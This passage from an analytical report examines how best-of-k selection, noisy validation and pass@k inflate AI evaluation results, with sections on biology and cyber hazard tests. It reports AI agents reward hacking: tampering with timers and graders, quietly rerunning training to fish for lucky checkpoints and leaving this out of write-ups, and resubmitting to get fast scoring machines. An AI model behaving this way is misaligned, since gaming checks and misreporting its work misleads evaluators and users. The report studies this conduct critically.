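Brilliantov and colleagues tried three changes to their independent attempts, with 12 hours of attempts per competition. The first added strict validation rules to the agent's instructions. The second had an agent build a simple solution with a sound validation method, and all later attempts started from that solution. In the third, which resembled AIRA2's procedure, the program around the agent set aside a fixed validation set and withheld its labels.

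| Version | Self-selection | Oracle selection | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Strict validation rules | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| Shared starting solution | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |
| Hidden validation set | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |

The shared starting solution reduced the gap most but gave the user the lowest score. It lowered the best attempt's score by more than it improved the selection, probably because attempts that start from the same solution explore less. Reducing the gap is therefore not enough on its own. The strict rules gave the best self-selected result, but the improvement of about one point is well within the margin of error.

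The hidden validation set didn't improve the result, although a similar procedure had helped AIRA2 by about 15 points. One difference is that AIRA2 uses validation scores throughout the search, so a false score can misdirect hours of later work. Independent attempts use them only for the final choice, where there is less to gain, and withholding data still leaves less for training. The result also casts some doubt on the idea that incomparable scores explain most of the gap, since a common validation set should then have reduced it more, but the confidence intervals are too wide to settle this.

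Asking agents to check their work more carefully doesn't seem to help when they can only check it on the same visible cases. Cole and colleagues had agents spend another hour on finished solutions to two OWE-Bench tasks. They told some agents to test each change on the visible cases and to keep the original solution if nothing did better. These agents returned the solution unchanged 18% of the time, compared with 3% for agents with neutral instructions, but their hidden scores were no higher. In nearly nine out of ten runs where the extra hour made the hidden score worse, the visible score had stayed the same or risen.

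## When the best score is luck or an exploit

When validation scores are noisy, picking the attempt with the highest score can still find a good one, but that score will, on average, overstate the attempt's quality. The winning attempt usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because measurement error raised its score.

### Why the winning score overstates the winner

Suppose the true quality of an agent's attempts has a standard deviation s of 0.10, and each score adds an independent measurement error with a standard deviation e of 0.05. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.10² + 0.05²), or about 0.112. If quality and error are both normally distributed, the highest of eight scores averages 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the reported gain is about 0.159.

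The real gain is smaller. The correlation between score and true quality is 0.10 / 0.112, or 0.894, so the true quality of the chosen attempt is on average 0.894 × 0.10 × 1.42 above the mean, which is about 0.127. The other 0.032 is luck. In general, the share of the reported gain that is real equals

s² / (s² + e²)

which is 80% in this case. The share stays the same for any number of attempts, but the overstatement itself grows, from 0.032 with eight attempts to 0.039 with 16.

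The table shows what happens to the best of eight attempts when the measurement error changes.

| True spread | Measurement error | Reported gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.159 | 0.127 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.201 | 0.101 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.071 | 0 |

A noisier test increases the apparent gain from best-of-k while reducing the real gain. In the last row, all the attempts are equally good, so the apparent gain of 0.071 from taking the best of eight is entirely due to noise.

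On the flight-delay task, with its large validation set, about 98% of the reported gain should be real. In the earlier melanoma example, where the scoring error was twice the true spread, only 20% of the gain would be real.

Scoring the chosen attempt again on fresh data removes the bias. The new error played no part in the choice, so it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, and the new score averages 0.127 above the mean. A single new score is still uncertain by 0.05, but the average of 25 independent scores is uncertain by only 0.01. The evaluator has to report the new score alone, since averaging it with the old one keeps half of the bias. Re-scoring several finalists and keeping the best brings back a smaller bias.

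A benchmark that selects a run by validation score and reports its hidden test score already evaluates that run on data that didn't influence the choice. Oracle results are inflated because they use the test score both to choose the run and to evaluate it.

Whether a gain counts as luck also depends on whether the user keeps the trained model or the training method. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the model's initial weights. If a lucky seed produces a model that also does well on new data, a user who keeps that model has a real gain. But a user who wants the method will run it again with other seeds, and won't get the gain that came from the lucky one. Testing a method therefore requires re-scoring it with new seeds. METR did this and found that some gains on the NanoGPT speedrun were noise.

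### Agents that keep their own lucky runs

An agent can inflate its result by selecting lucky runs before anyone else sees them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a case from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress. They asked two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. They compared the results with a recently published method that the agents had never seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

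When progress stalled, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave even a useless method more chances to score well. The logs show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol's write-up didn't mention that it had done any.

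Epoch AI excluded the gains from these reruns and found that Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's method achieved 35% of the published method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after Owen and Bye counted just the legitimate part and adjusted for its slower training. They consider the reruns likely reward hacking, though they can't tell how much was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. The statistical problem is the same either way. Keeping the best of several runs is legitimate if the user wants one trained model, but the task here was to find a method.

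Agents can also handle noise well. In speedrun tests by the AI company Prime Intellect, the instructions gave a slightly high estimate of the noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42 runs, the agent also discovered that repeating the same program with the same seed gives slightly different results, because GPUs don't perform every calculation identically each time. This noise is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that knows about it can test two methods on the same seed and detect smaller differences with the same amount of compute. Stronger agents may be more likely to take such care, so measuring the noise may not have caused the better scores.

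### A larger pool with a worse winner

Extra attempts can even do harm when a bad solution gets a very high score, as with the bugs in self-reported scores. Smith found an example in *The Little Scientist* (2026) while testing whether a language model writes better programs if it has to follow the scientific method. The programs had to find short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. A quick test with 15 synthetic datasets guided the work, and Smith later checked whether good scores on it carried over to real DNA data for 53 proteins.

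For comparison, Smith collected programs the model had written in one attempt each, 114 with a prompt that prescribed the scientific method and 88 with a prompt that didn't. On the quick test, they averaged 0.764 and 0.780, respectively. The expected best of 15 was about 0.846 with either prompt, so best-of-k seemed to raise scores a good deal.

Smith then scored 197 of these programs on the real DNA and simulated what a user would get by picking the program with the highest quick-test score from samples of increasing size. As the sample grew, the real score of the chosen program rose and then levelled off for the second prompt, but fell for the first. The program with the highest quick-test score in the first prompt's pool was faulty, and a larger sample was more likely to include it. A random sample of 15 from the 114 programs in that pool includes it 13% of the time, and a sample of 57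 includes it half the time.

Up to a quick-test score of about 0.87, better scores generally went with better programs. But the program that did best on real DNA scored 0.876 there and only 0.802 on the quick test. Anyone choosing the best of 15 by quick-test score would probably not have picked it.

A rare fault can outweigh the benefit of more attempts. Suppose, for example, that sound attempts have an average quality of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that their scores rank them perfectly by quality. Suppose also that one attempt in a hundred is faulty and has a true quality of 0.20, but scores higher than every sound attempt.

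| Attempts | Chance that a faulty attempt wins | Expected true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 8 | 8% | 0.61 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.61 |
| 32 | 28% | 0.57 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.48 |

With 64 attempts, the user does slightly worse than with one, although the reported score keeps rising.

The decline Smith found depends on one program in one of the two pools, so we can't tell from it how common such cases are. But in the same study, Smith also found a similar problem when agents kept revising their programs to raise the quick-test score. In the run with the highest quick-test score, the score on real DNA rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then dropped to 0.699. In related experiments, programs that reached about 1.0 on the quick test either scored 0.58 to 0.60 on real DNA or found no patterns at all.

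The study's best result on real DNA was a score of 0.882, from a program produced by an evolutionary search. Two more runs of the same search produced programs that scored 0.805 and 0.702. The first program may well be good, but its score is a poor predictor of how well a program from another run would score.

### Why agents overfit less than theory allows

Researchers have reused popular benchmarks for years, and improvements on them have mostly carried over to new data. Heavy use of a validation score therefore doesn't always make it unreliable, though Smith's results might suggest otherwise. In theory, an agent that consults the same validation set many times can still overfit it until the score is a poor guide to performance on new data.

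In June 2026, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a possible explanation, which is that successful machine learning methods are short to describe. A short description has little room for information about the quirks of a validation set. The underlying theorem covers a choice among M models that is fixed before anyone sees the validation data. If each example's error lies between 0 and 1 and there are n validation examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ no model's validation result differs from its true result by more than

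√(ln(2M / δ) / 2n)

If the choice is among k independent attempts that didn't use the validation data, M equals k. With 5,000 validation examples and 95% confidence, the limit is 2.4 percentage points for eight attempts and 3.3 points for a thousand. With only 100 examples, the limit for eight attempts is 17 points. The limit therefore depends much more on the size of the validation set than on the number of attempts.

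An agent that revises its work after each score could end up with any of a vast number of models, so the limit might be too loose to be useful. Bertran and colleagues checked how much information agents needed from the validation set. They gave Claude Opus agents eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. The agents could submit models for scoring but couldn't see the validation examples.

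In one experiment, a second agent summarised the winning method in at most 32 tokens (word fragments). A third agent then built a model from this summary and the training data, without access to the first agent's code or the validation set. These models largely matched the originals. For one language model, for which the first agent had made about 30 non-default choices, even 16 tokens were enough, but performance dropped sharply at eight.

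In another experiment, the agent learned only whether each new model beat its previous best. Agents with this yes-or-no feedback did as well as agents that saw the numerical score, or better. Limiting the feedback also limits the error in the final model's validation accuracy. With 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and 5,000 validation examples, that error is at most 4.7 percentage points, at 95% confidence.

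The agents did overfit when the team gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the validation result at all costs. At 38 of the 102 points where an agent reached a new best, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data. This gap disappeared when another agent tried to rebuild the models from short summaries. Used as a test for this kind of overfitting, rebuilding caught every case and wrongly flagged 9% of the models that had not overfit.

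These results are consistent with Smith's because the two studies compared different things. Bertran's team took the validation data and the fresh data from the same source, and every task had thousands of validation examples. Smith compared synthetic data with real DNA. The theorem limits how far a score can differ from the score on more data of the same kind, but it can't show that this is the right kind of data. Smith's faulty program might well have scored high again on more synthetic data.

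### Reward hacking on RE-Bench

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring procedure instead of doing the intended work. Best-of-k favours any attempt that succeeds at this, especially on a scale with no upper limit. In RE-Bench's fine-tuning task, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's time of 47 seconds scores about 1.6. An exploit that makes the script appear to finish in one second would score 4.9. If seven attempts score 1.0 and the eighth uses this exploit, the median is still 1.0 and the mean is 1.5, but the best of eight is 4.9. On a task with a maximum score of 1, a cheating attempt can at best tie with an honest success.

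Before OpenAI released o3 in 2025, METR measured how often this happened with an early version of the model. It saw similar results with the released version.

| Task | Runs with reward hacking | Total runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry (RE-Bench) | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Rust programming contest scaffold (RE-Bench) | 12 | 28 | 43% |
| Optimize a kernel (RE-Bench) | 6 | 24 | 25% |
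| All RE-Bench runs counted | 39 | 128 | 30% |
| All HCAST runs | 8 | 1,087 | 0.7% |

All 39 cases came from three tasks. The agent interfered with the timer, copied an answer the grader had already computed, or altered the grader so that it always gave full marks. The total leaves out a task that allows only certain operations, because METR couldn't tell whether models that used forbidden operations were cheating or had forgotten the rule.

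At the kernel task's rate of reward hacking, there is a 90% chance that at least one of eight attempts involves it. The chance that such an attempt gets the best score is lower, because many of the exploits failed. METR also counted Rust task runs as reward hacking when o3 wrote code to read the contest answers, even though it had no access to them.

To find cheating on RE-Bench, METR staff read the runs with unusually high scores. Where they found reward hacking, they read every run of that task and found many more cases, these with ordinary scores. This approach doesn't work on HCAST, where no score exceeds 1, so METR had another language model flag suspicious runs for people to review.

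Each method misses some cases. METR tried both on RE-Bench runs of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and confirmed five cases of reward hacking. Two of the five turned up with both methods, two only with the language model, and one only with the search for high scores. Both methods also flagged many runs that had no reward hacking. An evaluator who inspects only the winning attempt will catch an exploit that decides the best-of-k result, provided they recognise it, but will underestimate how often the agent cheats.

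Excluding the cheating runs leaves fewer attempts to choose from. With eight attempts at the kernel task, an evaluator would expect to keep six, so the fair comparison is with another model's best of six. All 21 runs on Optimize LLM Foundry cheated, so none would remain.

Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR added various instructions to the Optimize LLM Foundry task and checked whether o3's first response described a plan to reward-hack. With the original prompt, it did in 80% of 20 runs. The rate was also 80% when o3 was asked not to cheat, 70% when asked not to reward-hack, and 95% when asked to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. With so few runs, these differences could be chance. However, o3 could often recognise the problem when asked. In one case, METR asked it ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

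### Claude Fable 5 on the CIFAR speedrun

Newer models still exploit scoring programs, and can do so while making real progress. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* (Fulcrum, July 2026) tested three models, with five runs each, on a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. The classifier has to reach 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, using one A100 GPU. All three models tried to change what the scoring program measured.

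Claude Fable 5 started from the record-holding program, which took 1.98 seconds. By the end of its runs, the scoring program showed an improvement of 22.0%. Fulcrum then removed the exploits from the best run's program and timed it 200 more times, and the improvement was 7.6%. The timing set-ups differed, so the gap between the two figures isn't an exact measure of cheating. The best run's program allows a closer comparison:

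| How the best program is timed | Seconds | Improvement on the record |
|---|---|---|
| All preparation counted, average over many machines | 1.828 | 7.6% |
| Some preparation left out of the timing | 1.766 | 10.7% |
| Also run on unusually fast machines | 1.726 | 12.7% |

The 7.6% was enough to beat the human record. Fable achieved it by first training on smaller versions of the pictures. This technique was known from other image contests but new to this one, and Fable found it in four of its five runs.

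Scoring jobs ran on different computers, and Fable kept submitting work to try to get a fast one, which is best-of-k sampling applied to luck alone. In one run it did this for about 60 rounds. The scoring program averaged repeated measurements of identical code, but in another run Fable submitted copies with trivial differences, so each copy got its own score. If machine speeds are normally distributed, the fastest of 60 is expected to be about 2.3 standard deviations faster than average, so the best score would improve even if the program never changed.

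Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on the record, so Fulcrum let them start from an older, slower program. Their measured improvements of 22.9% and 23.4% were similar to Fable's, but most of the gain came from shortening a training schedule that Fulcrum had deliberately made longer than necessary. A percentage improvement can therefore be large simply because the starting program was easy to speed up.

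Fulcrum's remedies were to include the preparation in the timing, average over many machines and allow only one class of machine. Re-scoring alone would have removed the luck but not the advantage from untimed preparation, because that advantage recurs on every run.

Fable often turned to these tricks after finishing its genuine improvements, when the scaffold prompted it to keep going. Under its instructions, only its best-scoring solution would count, and work would continue until the time or token budget ran out. Evaluators often use such instructions to stop agents from giving up early, as GPT-4o did on MLE-bench, but an agent with no good ideas left may use the rest of its budget trying to exploit the scoring program.

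## Why knowledge questions and pass/fail hazard tasks rarely allow selection

Noise and exploits can mislead a user who selects by score, but on many other AI tests the user has no score to select by. Best-of-k helps a user only under three conditions:

- Attempts at the same task differ in quality.
- The user has a cheap checker, meaning a procedure that shows whether or how well an attempt succeeded before the user has to rely on it.
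- Failed attempts cost little.

Each condition corresponds to a factor in the earlier formula for the gain from self-selection, ρσm. The spread σ measures how much attempts differ, and the correlation ρ measures how good the checker is. The factor m grows with the number of attempts, and the consequences of failure limit that number. The gain is zero if any of the three factors is zero.

| Kind of task | Do attempts differ? | Does the user have a cheap checker? | Are failures cheap? |
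|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning engineering | Yes | Usually, a validation score | Yes, they cost computing time |
| Multiple-choice question | On some questions | No | Yes, unless the user acts on a wrong answer |
| Written advice on biology or chemistry | Often only in wording | No | Asking is cheap, trying the advice is not |
| Biological prediction with labelled data | Yes | Yes, a validation score | Yes |
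| Capture-the-flag exercise | Yes | Yes, the flag | Yes |
| Attack on a defended live network | Yes | Usually, the access gained | No |

### Guessing on multiple-choice questions

Suppose a model knows nothing about a subject and picks at random among four options. One answer is right 25% of the time, and the chance that at least one of k answers is right is

1 − 0.75^k

which is 68% for four answers, 90% for eight and 99% for 16. A pass@8 of 90% is therefore no evidence of knowledge. Someone who gets the eight guesses and has to choose one is still right only 25% of the time.

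Pass@k can even rank models in the wrong order. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and gives the same answers on every attempt has a pass@8 of 60%, well below the random guesser's 90%.

Some tests make guessing harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on tests and safeguards published with the model, includes 322 virology questions with four to ten statements each. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. With four statements there are 15 possible selections, so a random guesser has a pass@8 of 42%. With ten there are 1,023, and the guesser's pass@8 falls below 1%. A high pass@8 on the longer questions would show that the model can produce right answers, but it wouldn't help a user pick them out.

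Users can easily check the answers to some knowledge questions, for example by substituting a solution into an equation or looking up a date. Selection works in these cases, but a user who can look up the answer that easily hardly needs the model.

### What a majority vote can add

A user without a checker can ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. This majority vote relies only on agreement, so it favours the model's usual answer even when that answer is wrong.

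*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) shows the limit of voting with two tasks that each have one right and one wrong answer. The model is right more than half the time on one task and less than half the time on the other. If its chances are 60% and 40%, a majority vote over nine answers raises the first to 73% and lowers the second to 27%. The average stays at 50%, even as many more votes push the chances toward 100% and 0%. Yet at least one of nine answers is right about 99% of the time on either task, so pass@9 suggests near-perfect performance that voting can't achieve.

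Real questions aren't so evenly balanced, and voting usually helps a little. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) asked two small, older models all 198 four-option science questions in GPQA Diamond, each at least 64 times.

| Model | Accuracy of one answer | Accuracy of a 64-answer vote | Questions where voting made a right answer less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% |
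| Llama-3-8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% |

Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on most questions but raised the average chance, because it helped a lot on a few. The two largest gains were 66 and 70 percentage points. A stronger model should lose less from voting, since its most common answer is right more often.

Trusting the majority vote only when the answers mostly agreed didn't work well for these models. On the questions where Qwen's answers agreed most, the majority was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, barely better than guessing and worse than on the questions where its answers agreed least.

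Bahuguna found that Qwen's confidence didn't help to choose between answers to the same question either, because right answers came with no more confidence than wrong ones. Confidence was somewhat informative when comparing different questions. When one of Qwen's answers differed from the majority, the model was typically just as confident in it, and in the median case it gave the letter it chose at least several hundred million times the probability of the next-best letter.

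When a model's most common answer is wrong, taking more votes doesn't correct it. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that extra samples don't guarantee improvement, using a case where several wrong answers are each more likely than the right one. Even weighting the votes with an accurate scoring model doesn't solve the problem in that case.

Selection has less room to improve the results of stronger models. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) collected 16 responses per question from three models on 150 questions. The majority answer was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 responses was right in 87.7%. A perfect checker could therefore have added at most 9.3 percentage points. In 57% of the cases where the majority answer was wrong, none of the responses was right.

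Voting also requires answers that are easy to compare. Sixteen answers to a four-option question fall into at most four groups, but sixteen long plans for an experiment may all differ. Someone would have to decide which differences matter, and that takes some of the expertise the user lacks.

### Written advice on biology and chemistry

A written answer about a laboratory problem is hard to check without doing the experiment. Two answers can give different causes for the same failure and both sound convincing. A specialist may be able to tell which is right, but a person who depends on the model for expertise usually can't.

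Anthropic saw this in tests for the September 2026 system card of Claude Mythos 5.1. It asked experts and non-experts to seek the model's help with biological and chemical weapons scenarios. People who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. Some of the model's figures were wrong by a factor of ten, and others were guesses.

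Asking the same model for a second opinion is a poor substitute for a checker. Mythos 5.1 tended to present optimistic plans and play down obstacles, then readily revised the plans when someone objected. But the user has to know what is wrong to raise the right objection. The attempts may also be too similar for selection to help, since participants reported that the model kept arriving at the same design however they prompted it.

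Physical trials can check the advice, but each one requires materials, equipment and skilled work, and may take days or weeks. A mistake with dangerous substances can harm the person doing the work. Colleagues or suppliers may notice unusual activity, and companies that make DNA to order screen customers' requests. When a long procedure fails, the result may not show which step was wrong. A model can produce hundreds of plans in an afternoon, but few people could test more than a handful of them.

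Repeated access to a model can still be dangerous. OpenAI expects that someone trying to cause severe harm would need repeated, tailored help across many steps, so it worries less about a single response that gets past one of its safeguards. But a person who reports each result back to the model and asks what to do next is making one long attempt, and best-of-k over independent answers doesn't measure that kind of help.

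### How system cards score biology questions

OpenAI uses four question sets to judge whether a model could help a novice create a known biological threat. The questions test practical laboratory knowledge, such as why a procedure failed. The alert level is roughly the 80th-percentile expert score, except on the tacit knowledge test, where it is the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

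| Test | Questions | GPT-6 Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | Alert level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting with images | 322 | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI reports no pass@k for these tests. It adjusts instead for refusals, because a test can also understate capability when the model refuses questions it could answer. Counting every refusal as correct gives a cautious upper bound. On the tacit knowledge test, this adds 16 questions to Astra's correct total and moves it from below the alert level to above it.

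SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, leaves out refused questions instead of counting them as correct. It scored a pre-release version of Astra at 57.8% on its virology test. How an evaluator treats refusals can therefore change a result by several points, even when nobody repeats an attempt.

Anthropic averages scores over all trials. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on Anthropic's version of the virology test, compared with 0.221 for the average expert. If users can't tell good answers from bad ones, an average reflects what they will get from the model better than pass@k does.

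One of Anthropic's tests comes closer to pass@k. It measures whether a model can design DNA that gets past suppliers' screening, and Anthropic counts the targets, out of ten, for which the model meets all five grading criteria. Mythos 5.1 did this for one target, and only once. More trials can raise this count, but they can also add grading errors to it. Anthropic warns that the automatic grader may pass designs that wouldn't work and reject approaches that would. Anthropic plans to retire the test.

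### Biology tasks with a computable score

Some hazard-related tests in biology closely resemble machine learning engineering. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model receives 5,000 variants of the protein shell of AAV, a harmless virus used to carry genes in gene therapy. Each variant comes with a laboratory measurement of how well the shell assembles around its DNA. The model then predicts this measurement for 1,100 other variants, and its score is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured values. Astra scored 0.528, above a simple baseline's 0.288 but below the alert level of 0.600.

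All three conditions can hold here. Attempts may use different methods, and a failed one wastes only computing time. The user can set aside some of the 5,000 measured variants as a validation set and keep the attempt that predicts them best.

Anthropic also tests predictions about AAV shells, but in the main version of its task the model gets no measurements. It has to rely on its knowledge of biology and submits its predictions once. The score is an AUC, which is continuous like OpenAI's, but a user with eight sets of predictions could not tell which was best. The user could average them, which is closer to voting than to selection. Anthropic ran eight attempts and judged the model by their mean score.

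The choice between mean and best score can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. In another of Anthropic's tests, a model receives RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of other sequences and designs new ones. Anthropic compares the results with those of 57 skilled people and sets two thresholds, at the 75th percentile of the human scores and at the top human score. The model's mean score over eight attempts has to exceed them.

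Mythos 5.1 performed above the 90th percentile on prediction but didn't reach the higher threshold. One of its eight attempts beat the top human, so the model would have crossed that threshold under a best-of-eight rule. A user could probably capture part of that gain by testing each attempt on measured sequences held back from training. The comparison wouldn't be quite fair to the human participants, though, since the model would get eight attempts.

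The design half of the task already includes a kind of oracle selection, because its main score is the true performance of the best sequence in a submission. A user could identify that sequence only by measuring the sequences. Anthropic now also reports the median performance of all the designed sequences, which better reflects what a user would get from an untested design.

OpenAI has three newer prediction tests based on unpublished laboratory data. They cover the effects of mutations on a human protein, the entry of coronaviruses into cells, and the joint evolution of bacterial viruses and the DNA of their hosts. Astra scored below the alert level on all three. On the human protein test, Astra scored 0.40 and a version trained not to refuse scored 0.35, and OpenAI reports the higher score. This is a small case of selection by the evaluator, but both scores are well below the alert level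 of 0.60.

A score that is easy to compute can still be an unreliable way to judge designs. In an older test, models designed DNA sequences to bind particular proteins, and a neural network called BPNet estimated how well they would bind. Anyone with BPNet could score thousands of designs. But OpenAI is retiring the test, partly because a higher BPNet score doesn't establish that a sequence actually binds better. A user who kept the highest-scoring of many designs might be selecting for BPNet's mistakes, much as Smith's quick test on synthetic DNA favoured a faulty program.

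### Capture-the-flag exercises

Cybersecurity tests are mostly pass/fail, but repeated attempts can still help a great deal. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the attacker succeeds by finding a secret called the flag. An attacker who finds it knows at once that the attack worked and can discard the failed attempts. Pass@k therefore describes a result that the attacker could obtain in practice.

*Cyber-Zero* (2025) counts an attempt as successful if its flag matches exactly. OpenAI reports results from SRE-Bench, in which agents must figure out how a program works without its source code, and from CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios. The single-attempt figures for SRE-Bench come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

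| Test | Model | Average attempt | At least one success | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU CTF Bench | Cyber-Zero-14B | 7.7% | 9.6% | 2 |
| SRE-Bench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% | 4 |
| SRE-Bench | GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 4 |
| CyScenarioBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 60% | – |
| CyScenarioBench | GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 90% | – |

The gains again depend on how difficulty varies between tasks. If all SRE-Bench programs were equally hard for Sol, four attempts would solve 96% of them. Sol actually solved 68.7%, leaving 82 of the 262 unsolved, so many seem to be beyond its ability or nearly so. Astra fails on about 31 programs in a typical attempt, but only two remained unsolved after four attempts. Most of its failures were therefore on programs it can solve, but not reliably.

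SRE-Bench has no flag, so its pass@4 is a less certain guide to what a user could get. An agent can run the program and compare its behaviour with the proposed explanation, but the agent may still miss one of the six objectives in a full solution.

A flag is a good check of success for an attacker, but it can mislead an evaluator about how an agent succeeded. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026), a study of 1,435 attempts at 240 challenges, explains that an agent may carry out the intended attack, find the flag exposed, remember a published solution or guess. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. More attempts give an agent more chances to find such a shortcut, so pass@k can overstate its skill at the intended task.

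ExploitGym, a test with 869 known vulnerabilities, generates a new flag during the run so the agent can't remember it, and has an AI judge check that the agent used the intended vulnerability. In Anthropic's runs, the judge was the same model being tested.

Developers also count attempts differently on the same test. ExploitBench covers 41 vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, with 16 milestones for each. OpenAI pools five attempts. It counts a milestone if any attempt reached it, and gives full credit if any attempt achieved full control. Pooling can give a higher score than best-of-five because it combines milestones from different attempts.

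Astra scored 100% by this rule. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.8 milestones per attempt, or 74%, without reminders to continue. The two percentages can't be used to rank the models, because Astra's is based on the best results of five attempts and Mythos 5.1's is an average.

OpenAI also suspects that Astra's perfect score partly reflects memory. In one task, the model failed to exploit its assigned vulnerability, then recalled a different published one and succeeded with that. noze reports that Astra scored 39.0% on a version limited to vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ends.

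### When a failed attempt raises an alarm

An attacker can often prepare in private. For example, someone who wants to exploit a browser can install it on their own machine and try thousands of times. Each attempt is easy to check, because it either takes control of the machine or doesn't.

OpenAI's security experts had Astra do this in a laboratory, with up to 64 subagents. After 29 hours, the model had a working attack on a browser. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the released version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack. The attacker uses a private copy as a validation set, and success on it carries over only as far as the copy matches the target.

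Attacks on a live network are different because each failure may alert the defenders, a risk the tests seldom include. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), AISI describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, completed it in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

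Suppose the true success rate is 30% and failures have no consequences. An attacker then has an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts. Now suppose that each failed attempt has a probability d of ending the campaign, because the defenders notice and close the way in. If the success rate p stays the same until then, the chance of ever succeeding is

p / (p + d(1 − p))

however many attempts the attacker is willing to make.

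| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Success within five attempts | Success with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | 100% |
| 20% | 64% | 68% |
| 50% | 46% | 46% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% |

Even a moderate chance of being stopped removes most of the benefit of repeated attempts. In the last row the attacker effectively has one attempt, so the single-attempt score is the right measure. Current agents seem likely to lose some of the benefit in this way. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a test in realistic simulated networks, found that agents' results varied a lot from run to run, which favours repeated attempts, but that the agents left warning signals when defences were active.

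An alarm helps only if someone responds well. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) pitted attacking agents against an AI defender built on a small model called alias2-mini. The defender took some early action but failed to replace passwords, left the monitoring system on its default settings and locked itself out. The attackers compromised 11 machines in both cases, taking 4 hours 45 minutes with the defender and 4 hours 11 minutes without it. In the formula, d is the chance of an effective response, which can be much lower than the chance of detection.

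Attackers can also spread their attempts across many targets. A criminal group that doesn't care which company it breaks into can try a hundred companies once each, and an alarm at one may not warn the others. Pass@k is then informative again, as long as the attempts don't all fail for the same reason. But it greatly overstates the chance of success for an attacker who needs to get into a particular well-defended network.

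### The checker matters more than a continuous score

Flags and AAV predictions show that selection depends mainly on the checker. A flag is pass/fail, but an attacker can use it to pick the one success out of many failures. Predictions about AAV shells get a continuous score, but the user can select among them only if they have measurements.

A continuous score is still useful when the user can see it or a good estimate of it, because it ranks attempts that have the same pass/fail result. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts. Ranking the successful attempts would require a finer measure, such as how quickly or reliably each attack works.

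Partial credit can show progress even when a model never passes. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished AISI's 32-step network simulation, so its pass@k would be zero, but it completed 16 steps on average, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview. These averages help an evaluator see how close a model is to succeeding. They also matter to an attacker who needs access to only part of a network.

Continuous feedback can also improve an attempt in progress. METR, which tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, told Anthropic that the model is especially strong at tasks with "clear, continuous success metrics where objective feedback is abundant". An agent can keep working in the same direction if it sees its script getting faster, but when it is looking for a flag, it may learn little until it finds one.

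## Whether a best-of-k result reveals hidden capability

Evaluators who treat a best-of-k result as a sign of hidden capability rely on three premises:

1. On some tasks, the model occasionally produces a much better solution than its average one.
2. A user can identify that solution by its score.
3. The user can afford the attempts it takes to get one.

If all three hold for the same task and user, a single-attempt score understates what the model can deliver. Most of the dispute is about whether they all hold at once outside benchmarks.

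### Testing the premises

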